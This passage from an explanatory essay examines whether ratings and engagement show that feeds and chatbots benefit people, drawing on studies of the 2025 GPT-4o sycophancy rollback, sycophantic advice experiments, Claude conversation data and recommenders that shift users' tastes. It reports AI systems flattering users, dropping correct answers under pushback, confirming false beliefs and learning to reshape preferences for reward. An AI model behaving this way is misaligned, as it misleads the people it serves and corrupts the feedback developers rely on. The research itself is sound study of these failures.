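More Americans nevertheless say they prefer chronological feeds (46%) than algorithmic ones (26%), according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones. A company that counts hours of use gives these heavy users more weight than a poll does, so it could truthfully report that algorithmic ranking is popular even though most people who have a view prefer chronological feeds.

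There are at least three possible reasons for the reversal. People who like ranked feeds may use social media more. Heavy use may teach people to like ranking, the explanation that Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on the poll, favours. Or heavy users may be younger. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. Only 38% of under-30s had preferred algorithmic feeds in March 2023, which suggests that tastes are changing, but a series of polls can't show whether the feeds changed them.

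The poll and Instagram's figures can both be accurate. Someone may like the idea of a feed that no company has arranged and then dislike the one they get. They may also still want such a feed for reasons other than enjoyment, such as wanting to be sure they have seen everything their friends posted. To learn which explanation applies, a researcher would have to give people time to tidy up a chronological feed and then let them choose again.

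### Whether users would rather the platform did not exist

In all these comparisons, people keep using the platform. But before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with family and friends and some watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views, and afterwards they used Facebook less than before.

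People had typically asked for about $100 to give up Facebook for those four weeks. On a choice-based view of welfare, that is roughly what it was worth to them. But those who left were slightly happier, and afterwards they put a lower value on Facebook. They may have overestimated how much they would miss it, as people easily do with a habit. Later experiments before the 2020 election found that leaving improved emotional state by less, 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These gains are too small to suggest that the platforms make most users miserable, but they are hard to reconcile with a large benefit.

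Leonardo Bursztyn and other economists found that many American college students used a social media app they would have preferred not to exist. With real money at stake, the students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

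These answers are consistent if students use TikTok partly because everyone else does. A student who leaves alone misses jokes and invitations, but would miss much less if everyone else left too. Each student's daily use is a sensible choice given what the others are doing, and needn't involve weak will or a mistaken belief. A platform that studied each student's behaviour separately would see that they all chose to use it, but couldn't tell that many would pay for everyone to leave.

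## Whether liking a chatbot's answers tracks benefiting from them

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is more informative than a feed's log of taps. In April 2025 it used these ratings as a reward in training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Four days after the release began, OpenAI started withdrawing the update because it was sycophantic, meaning that it put agreeing with or flattering users ahead of truth or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

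### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. The weight on each reward shapes how the model behaves. A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes adding this reward, together with the update's other changes, weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

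A small change in the weights on rewards can have a large effect. Suppose a man asks whether he should put his savings into a café, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main reward gives the candid answer 2 and the flattering one 1, while the thumbs reward gives them 0 and 1.5. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5, the candid answer scores higher, at 2 to 1.75. At a weight of 1, the flattering answer scores higher, at 2.5 to 2. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the share of flattering answers would rise from 8% to 99%. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI gave none for its own weights. People really did like the flattering answers, so this fault also differs from the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues studied, in which a chatbot exploits errors in a reward model.

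The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four of the employees said that users preferred the answers from this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt wrong, because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that might have supported the team's judgment, and it based its decision on the users' reactions.

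Users complained at once. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The episode shows that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and return visits can all favour a model that its own makers later consider bad for people, because each records some form of approval. It doesn't show that most users disliked the flattery or that it harmed them, since the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users and the people in the A/B test had liked HH.

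Agarwal and colleagues proposed return visits as a sign of what people value on reflection. OpenAI similarly treats them as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The HH version of ChatGPT did better on that measure and was still a mistake. However, Agarwal and colleagues' method looks for lasting appeal, and OpenAI withdrew HH before anyone could see whether its appeal would fade.

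After the withdrawal, OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding over earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Case reports can't show how often this happens or how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model that outside experts judged safer but some users found cold. By October the head of ChatGPT was warning employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo linked to that warning set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

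### Sycophancy in ordinary models

Models that have not been withdrawn are also sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Any error would favor the writer, so this figure partly reflects ordinary mistakes. But on general requests for advice, where models could err in either direction, they also endorsed what people had done or planned far more often than human advisers did.

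Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. On three sets of two-choice questions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time, when a neutral model would average 50%. Instructing it to put accuracy ahead of agreement raised its final accuracy from 60% to 82% on factual questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. Its score on a general knowledge test with no such pressure hardly changed, going from 54% to 53%. So the model could already give many of the correct answers that it abandoned when users objected.

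Preference training is a likely cause of sycophancy, because research has found that people comparing answers sometimes prefer the ones that agree with them, even when those answers are no more truthful. Tests of finished models can't confirm this, since developers combine human comparisons with other kinds of training. The GPT-4o episode is more direct evidence, because the model became more sycophantic after OpenAI changed a reward, although OpenAI changed several other things at the same time.

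### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to study how sycophantic advice affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit quarrels and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving someone out, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

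Participants then rated the AI and said how far they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. The table shows how the answers of people who used the sycophantic AI differed from those of people who used the critical one. The AI ratings come from the first version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which covered only one of the two experiments on imagined conflicts.

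| What people reported | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People gave higher marks to the sycophantic chatbot's advice, which left them surer of themselves and less inclined to make peace. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that a human wrote the reply changed the effect on their judgement. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the effect. Participants called it objective or fair as often as they did the critical chatbot, so many of them apparently didn't notice that it was humouring them.

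It's less clear that the advice was bad for the participants. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had judged them wrong, so they were probably mistaken to feel more in the right. The real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, and some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. An apology may also help the other person more than the one who makes it. All these answers are intentions that people reported right after one conversation.

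Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that always took the user's side with one that always took the opposite side, so their experiment can't show how either compares with a balanced adviser or with no advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot as the comparison in a study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. The two studies measured different things, so the second is not a failed replication of the first, but it suggests that the critical chatbot produced part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

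The critical chatbot condemned people's behaviour for eight rounds, yet this lowered its ratings only slightly, which is perhaps surprising. Many people seem willing to hear that they were wrong. But training can magnify a modest advantage, so even a small average preference for flattery could have a large effect on the finished chatbot.

### Liking and wanting over four weeks

A rating taken after a single conversation may also be a poor guide to the hundredth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotions or claiming to have had its own experiences.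 They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned people to a version, and to either personal topics or British politics.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired somewhat of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the others. Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, when the relationship-seeking versions have their greatest advantage.

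Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Kirk and colleagues draw on addiction research, which separates liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a person can come to want something more while enjoying it less. The researchers measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt when their conversations ended. This sadness increased over the month with every version, and faster with the warmer ones. The table gives the overall differences between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

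| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points |
| Likeable | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Emotional health here combines depression, anxiety and general well-being, and social health combines loneliness and social connection. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small effects over a month. The warm versions did people no measurable good or harm, although people liked them more, missed them more and wanted more of the same.

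Some of the evidence on wanting is weaker than it looks. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and a little regret at the end of a pleasant routine is hardly a sign of dependence. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but want it more, but chance alone would put 25% in that group if the two trends were unrelated and equally likely to go either way. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person ended up in that group for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 among people who also discussed personal topics.

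These results count against treating continued use as proof of benefit. They also fit Heathwood's view that only genuine attraction matters for well-being, since someone can be sad to lose a chatbot that no longer gives them much pleasure.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested flattery itself by assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations in three weeks. The researchers chose the topics because they involved something unwise that the user was doing or considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better after their conversations than those with the other two, and felt more understood. Compared with the neutral group, they didn't become humbler about their own opinions or feel better understood by other people.

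They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent as much time with other people as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot offers understanding without effort, friends and family start to seem worse by comparison. The gap is small, though it appeared after only three weeks. Satisfaction was one of many exploratory outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated.

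### What Claude users gave a thumbs-up

Experiments like these rely on chatbots that researchers altered and people they paid. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of risk:

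- The chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- It might replace their values, as when a user asks whether they are a good person and accepts the verdict.
- It might direct their actions, as when a user sends a partner messages that the chatbot wrote word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

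The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held across topics, so it isn't just that people who discuss relationships rate generously.

A risk of harm doesn't mean that harm has happened. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message and gets a good one has delegated an action that matters to them, but has every reason to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual harm. Ratings were well below average when users had visibly acted against their own values or made judgements at odds with them. Some of these users had sent a message the chatbot wrote and come back to say "it wasn't me". These low ratings are less reassuring than they seem, because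 they follow partly from the method. The classifier used expressions of regret to find these cases, and people who say they regret taking advice are unlikely to praise it.

Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had come to believe something false, even though some had acted on the belief by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. People can give a thumbs-down for a bad outcome only if they know about it, and someone a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy thinks they have learned something important.

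Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would pass these preferences on to a chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit risky answers and collected 32 answers to each from a Claude model. Then they had a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choose the best answer from larger and larger sets. If the reward model had favoured risky answers as users did, the proportion of them among its choices should have risen as the sets grew. It hardly changed. Training on broader standards than approval seems to have removed most of the preference for risky answers, but it didn't create a preference against them. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes graded answers differently when there was no apparent difference between them, which could have hidden a small preference.

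### When more flattery stops pleasing people

The best evidence that people can cope with sycophantic advice comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 Americans decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as forecasting a company's earnings, working out a tax bill or dividing money with a stranger. For each task, people said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one told to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot at all, and then made their final choice.

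The ordinary chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had talked to nobody. On tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the conversations to drive people further apart. The conversations probably helped because even a flattering chatbot passes on useful facts, and regular users have learned to discount the flattery.

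The extra sycophancy reduced this convergence, though it didn't push people further apart than having no conversation. People also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less keen to use it again. So in this experiment, people liked the chatbot less when it benefited them less. That may be because people have little pride at stake in a tax calculation. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were discussing their own behaviour, and may have had more reason to want the chatbot to take their side.

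Naveed and Fain also found that making GPT-5.4-mini more sycophantic didn't improve its ratings. About 200 people discussed questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, using either the ordinary model, one of two more sycophantic versions, or the version that put accuracy first. Average satisfaction with the accuracy-first version was 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the ordinary model, and people also found it less respectful and less trustworthy.

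Approval therefore seems to peak at a moderate level of flattery, much as Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred moderately warm chatbots. Today's models may already be near that peak, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend towards greater sycophancy when they compared 102 other models. If so, competition for users won't keep making chatbots more flattering, but it won't make them as candid as they could be either, because the most popular version abandoned more correct answers under pressure than the accurate one did.

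The low ratings for the accurate version don't prove that users misjudged it. It did better on factual questions that the participants never asked, and the question of the four-day week has no correct answer. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The accurate version led people to add more words, but the finished emails were no better. The accurate version was also instructed to hold its position when challenged, so people may have disliked its manner more than its honesty.

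### Asking whether an answer helped

A defender of ratings could reply that developers should ask people how helpful a chatbot is rather than how much they like it. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable but no more helpful, and their views didn't change all month. A developer training on helpfulness ratings would have had no reason to make the chatbot warmer.

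Another result from the same experiment supports the reply. People who discussed personal topics liked their conversations slightly more than those who discussed politics (by 2.1 points) but found them less helpful (by 4.3 points). After a month, their emotional health was also worse, by 0.06 standard deviations, so only the helpfulness rating differed in the same direction as health. The effect on health is tiny, and people may mean different things by help with a family problem and help with a policy debate, but this is one of the few studies with several kinds of rating and a later measure of how people were doing.

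The same question works less well for flattery. In the three-week study, people rated conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging one. Ibrahim and colleagues learned more by asking about particular qualities. They had 500 other people try all three chatbots without labels and pick one to continue with, and 55% picked the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective. A developer who asked only which chatbot people wanted to keep talking to would have missed these differences.

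The two studies probably differ in how well users can judge the answers for themselves. Users can tell that a chatbot's jokes didn't help them plan a budget, but when it says they were right to walk out on a friend, they can't judge the advice as easily, because advice they believe will seem both helpful and true. Better wording can separate the pleasure of a conversation from its usefulness only as far as users can judge the usefulness, and with advice about a quarrel, they may not be able to do so until they have spoken to the friend again.

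## Which preferences count when a system changes them

Someone who gets bad advice about a quarrel with a friend may discover that it was bad the next time the two speak. If a system changes what a person wants, the person may find nothing wrong, because the outcome satisfies their new preferences. Their ratings rise, and a developer who looks only at ratings will count the change as an improvement.

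### How changing tastes can pay

Suppose a viewer rates documentaries 6 out of 10 and outrage clips 4. Feed A shows him documentaries and does not change his tastes. Feed B shows him outrage clips every evening, and after ten evenings he rates clips 9 and documentaries 3. Engineers train the ranker to maximise the total of his ratings.

Feed B scores 4 an evening for the first ten evenings, while feed A would score 6, so feed B falls 20 points behind. Feed B then scores 9 an evening and overtakes feed A on the seventeenth evening. A ranker trained on two-week totals would therefore show feed A's documentaries, while one trained on monthly totals would show feed B's outrage clips.

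A ranker can learn to change people's preferences without any engineer intending it. To raise long-run reward, it has to predict how people will respond to what it shows, and changes in their tastes are part of the response. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that some tastes earn more reward than others because more content may suit them and because a strong taste produces more engagement than a mild one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for a simple setting in which preferences can change once and never change back. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change earns more reward over a long enough period. In the example here, the average is 9 after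 the change and 6 without it.

Training on shorter periods rules out only influence that takes many steps to work or to be rewarded. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and reduces users' trust in the platform later, so a ranker trained one step at a time will favour it. According to the 2024 paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods.

### Four standpoints

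The same paper compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should judge what a system does. Four of them give these totals for the two feeds over thirty evenings:

| Tastes used to judge each evening | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| His tastes today | 180 | 120 |
| The tastes each feed leaves him with | 180 | 270 |
| The tastes he has that evening | 180 | 220 |
| The tastes he would have had anyway | 180 | 120 |

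A user now rates an evening of feed A at 6 and an evening of feed B at 4. After a month of feed B, he would rate B at 9 and A at 3.

Judging by today's tastes protects him from feed B, but it also holds him to what he wants now. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who currently endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he was about to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar worry about whole societies, whose values change between generations. The rule also doesn't prevent influence. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system serving his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

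Judging a system by the preferences people end up with has some appeal, since people often understand their lives better looking back. But this rule lets the system do anything to people that they will approve of afterwards, including lowering their hopes. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF comes close to this rule, because people compare answers after reading them. An answer can win by flattering the reader or hiding information.

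Judging each evening by the person's tastes that evening seems fair to them. Rankers trained with reinforcement learning on long-run engagement follow the same rule, which made feed B worthwhile after seventeen evenings.

The remaining rule uses the tastes the viewer would have had without the system. In the table, it gives the same result as using today's tastes because nothing else was going to change them. If he had been about to tire of documentaries and rate them 3, the rule would allow the feed to switch to clips, which he rates 4. This avoids holding him to his current tastes, but it gives a tutor no credit for teaching a child to enjoy mathematics if the child would never have come to enjoy it otherwise. It also depends on the tastes the viewer would have had, which nobody can observe.

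Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, under which a system may act only if every set of preferences it could bring about rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Suppose an evening without a feed is worth 5 to the viewer whatever his tastes. Feed A is worth 6 by today's tastes but 3 by those that feed B would create, and feed B is worth 9 by the new tastes but 4 by today's. The rule forbids both feeds, because each is worth less than 5 by one set of tastes. But the tastes that rule out feed A will exist only if the platform runs feed B, so the rule seems to give them too much weight. Carroll and colleagues object that the rule will often permit no action at all.

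### A penalty tested on simulated users

The 2022 paper proposes that, before releasing a new ranker, platforms estimate how it would shift users' preferences. The experiments used only simulated users, because checking the estimates required knowing the users' true preferences. Each user's taste was a point on a circle. Users chose more predictably in some parts of the circle, so a ranker could gain engagement by moving them there.

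Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories to infer users' preferences from their choices and predict how a different ranker would change those preferences. They then trained rankers with and without a penalty for shifting preferences. The table shows how well what each ranker showed matched users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

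| Ranker | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term ranker achieved the most engagement, but what it showed users had slightly negative value when judged by the tastes they started with. The penalty largely corrected this. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would accept. As expected, the penalised ranker did better in the last two columns, since the penalty rewards those quantities. The more useful result is that a ranker trained only on the model's simulated behaviour did almost as well as one trained on the users themselves.

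The experiment can't show how often real rankers shift preferences, because the researchers chose a setting that rewards doing so. The method also has to assume how preferences lead to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The random feed, which stood in for having no recommender, was not neutral, because users' tastes drifted under it too, towards the opposite side of the circle from where the other rankers pushed them.

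### Evidence from real feeds

Laboratory studies show that exposure to something can make people like it more or less. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues review two such experiments in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022). In one, each extra showing of an unfamiliar product design raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In the other, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and a minute into it. Curmei and colleagues also note that audits of real recommenders have not found effects as strong as mathematical models of polarisation predict.

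The largest experiment on a real feed, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), suggests that tastes are hard to change. An Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced the personalised feeds of about two million users with random posts for most of 2023. Among active Hindi-speaking users, views of toxic posts fell by 27% in a month but shares of them fell by only 20%, because people shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. Users who had seen the fewest toxic posts before the experiment now saw more but didn't share more. In a survey of over 8,000 users afterwards, political attitudes did not differ between those given random posts and those who kept personalised feeds, and the survey was precise enough to rule out a gap of five percentage points.

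Kalra concludes that users' existing tastes drive most of their behaviour. But a taste can outlast the feed that created it, so removing personalisation is a poor test of whether it changed users' tastes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them in a chronological feed.

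An effect of 0.12 is small. About 53% of the time, a random person from the group that switched would be more conservative than one from the group that didn't. Party allegiance did not change. People had also chosen their original feeds, so those who started with the algorithm may have differed in ways that made them harder to influence. Still, the result is good evidence that a deployed ranker changed what some people thought, and that turning it off would not have undone the change.

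A study of views on the war in Ukraine is weaker evidence about preferences, because such a view isn't a taste for one kind of post over another, though it may affect which policies someone wants. The month-long chatbot experiment by Kirk and colleagues came closer, since warmer versions made people more interested in AI companionship, but the researchers had altered those chatbots themselves. None of these studies shows a ranker shifting preferences because the shift helped it meet its objective, so that part of the argument rests on theory and simulation.

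Platform logs are unlikely to show whether the viewer's preferences have changed. If he watches more outrage clips this month, he may like them more, the ranker may be offering him more of them, or he may have liked them all along without knowing it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that people can discover their preferences only if their experience is varied enough. If every thriller a service shows someone has the same star, they can't learn whether they like thrillers or the star. A feed that narrows what people see can therefore leave them mistaken about their own tastes without changing those tastes.

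### Choosing for a changed self

This problem is older than recommendation feeds. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all say they love it and would never go back. But they now have vampires' preferences, and you can't know what it is like until you become one. Paul thinks having a child is similar. You can't choose rationally by imagining how much you will enjoy the result, because the experience will change both what you know and what you care about. You can, however, choose based on whether you want to discover who you would become.

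The satisfied users of feed B are like Paul's vampires, and we can learn little from surveying them about whether the viewer should join them. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the same difficulty in 2019 for policies that nudge people towards certain choices. Defenders of nudges often say that nudges make people better off by their own judgment, but if a nudge changes people's preferences, that judgment can differ before and after the nudge.

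Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group. Each self values an outcome in its own way, and the person should choose by a weighted average of those values. Suppose the viewer's present self gets weight w and the self he will become gets 1 − w. Feed A is worth 6 to both selves, because it doesn't change his tastes. Feed B, the outrage clips, is worth 4 to his present self and 9 to his future self, so its average is 4w + 9(1 − w). Feed A scores higher only if w is above 0.6, so a viewer who weighted both selves equally should choose Feed B.

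Averaging the present and later selves' ratings is valid only if a 9 means the same to both. If feed B mainly led him to give more extreme ratings, it would get the higher average without making him any happier. Harsanyi's problem of finding a common scale for different people's preferences also applies to one person's preferences at different times.

Paul and Pettigrew write about people who make their own choices. A man may decide to give his future self's preferences more weight and take up something he expects to dislike for a month. It doesn't follow that a video app may set those weights for him, especially if it earns more from one self than the other.

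### Why change alone is no fault

Suppose we replace the outrage clips with string quartets. The viewer rates them 4, listens for ten evenings, and then rates them 9. The numbers are the same as before, but most people would call this a musical education. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Good friends also change what we want.

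Recommenders can apparently change people's preferences for the better. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo sent 110 people daily recommendations of electronic music, a genre most of them neither knew nor particularly liked. Over twelve weeks, varied recommendations seem to have made them more open to it.

If we can't judge from the size of a change whether it is a fault, we have to look at how it came about. Franklin and colleagues point out that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. They may accept a taste they acquired by learning but reject one that came from a process they didn't notice, because they can't properly understand why they have it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need to know what caused a change in someone's moral views before deciding whether an AI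 system should follow it. If the change came from thinking harder about the question, the later view deserves more weight.

A music teacher usually does well by this standard. The pupil knows that the lessons are meant to change his taste, can ask why a passage is good, and can stop coming. The viewer of feed B doesn't know that the feed is changing his taste, and the only reason available for the ranker's choices is a prediction of his ratings. Openness about an influence may also weaken it. In the study of product designs, the effect of each showing fell from 0.2 points to 0.03 when people's attention was drawn to how unfamiliar the designs were. This differs from telling people that someone is trying to change their tastes, but it suggests that some of these shifts depend on people not noticing them.

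### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose limits on how. A system would try to improve its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints. It should avoid setting people's immediate wants against their longer-term values, leave them able to endorse what happened, limit how far it shifts their preferences, avoid adding to factual errors that shape those preferences, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

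The limit on influence is based on the gap between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline. Kanwal and Tran cap the gap at any one time, to prevent rapid change, and also cap the sum of the gaps over the whole period. If the baseline is no change, Feed B creates a gap of 8 points by lowering one rating by 3 and raising another by 5, so a cap of 2 would stop it early.

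As written, though, the formula measures how far a person is from the baseline, not how far they moved since yesterday, so it does not limit speed. A feed that shifted tastes by a tenth of a point an evening would also reach the cap after twenty evenings. Because the formula uses a sum, someone who came to like opera one point more would use up one point of the budget every evening from then on, and a budget of 100 would be gone in just over three months with no further change. And because the formula compares averages, it would register no influence from a feed that was equally likely to push a person hard in either of two opposite directions. Better formulas could fix these faults, and Kanwal and Tran, who have run no experiments, present theirs only as a sketch.

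The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for educational ones, and they admit that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose present course involves addiction or violence. The endorsement constraint doesn't help to choose a baseline, because it only requires that people approve at the end, and the viewer of feed B does. The factual-error constraint is more promising, since a company could check whether users' beliefs had become less accurate without deciding what they ought to like, although outrage clips can be accurate.

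The proposal would still improve on current practice if it made companies measure these shifts. A large shift would be a reason to investigate, which is how Carroll and colleagues suggested using their own measure in 2022. The investigator would then have to find out whether something like a music teacher or something like feed B had influenced the viewer, since either could have moved his ratings by the same 8 points.

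## Who may overrule a person's preferences

An investigator might conclude that a feed had changed a viewer's tastes for the worse, and the viewer might disagree. Any company or government that aims at something other than satisfying people's preferences will face such disagreements. Overriding people's judgement for their own good is called paternalism.

Suppose a man whose wife died in the spring asks a companion chatbot to talk to him each night until he falls asleep. He used to lie awake for two hours, and now he is asleep within forty minutes. He has also stopped ringing his sister in the evenings. A chatbot trained on his ratings would keep talking to him every night, and it isn't obvious that its developers should want it to do anything else.

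### The objection from paternalism

The developers know very little about him. They may believe that nightly conversations with a chatbot deepen loneliness, but be wrong in his case. Perhaps he will ring his sister again once he has slept properly for a month. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of researchers showed that even experts predict such effects badly. A developer who had made Kirk and colleagues' warmer chatbots colder for users' own good would have taken away something people liked, with no measurable benefit to them.

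A developer's mistakes also affect more people than a doctor's. A doctor who misjudges one patient can see him again next week, but a developer's mistaken rule applies to everyone who makes the same request. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use standalone AI systems each month at more than a billion.

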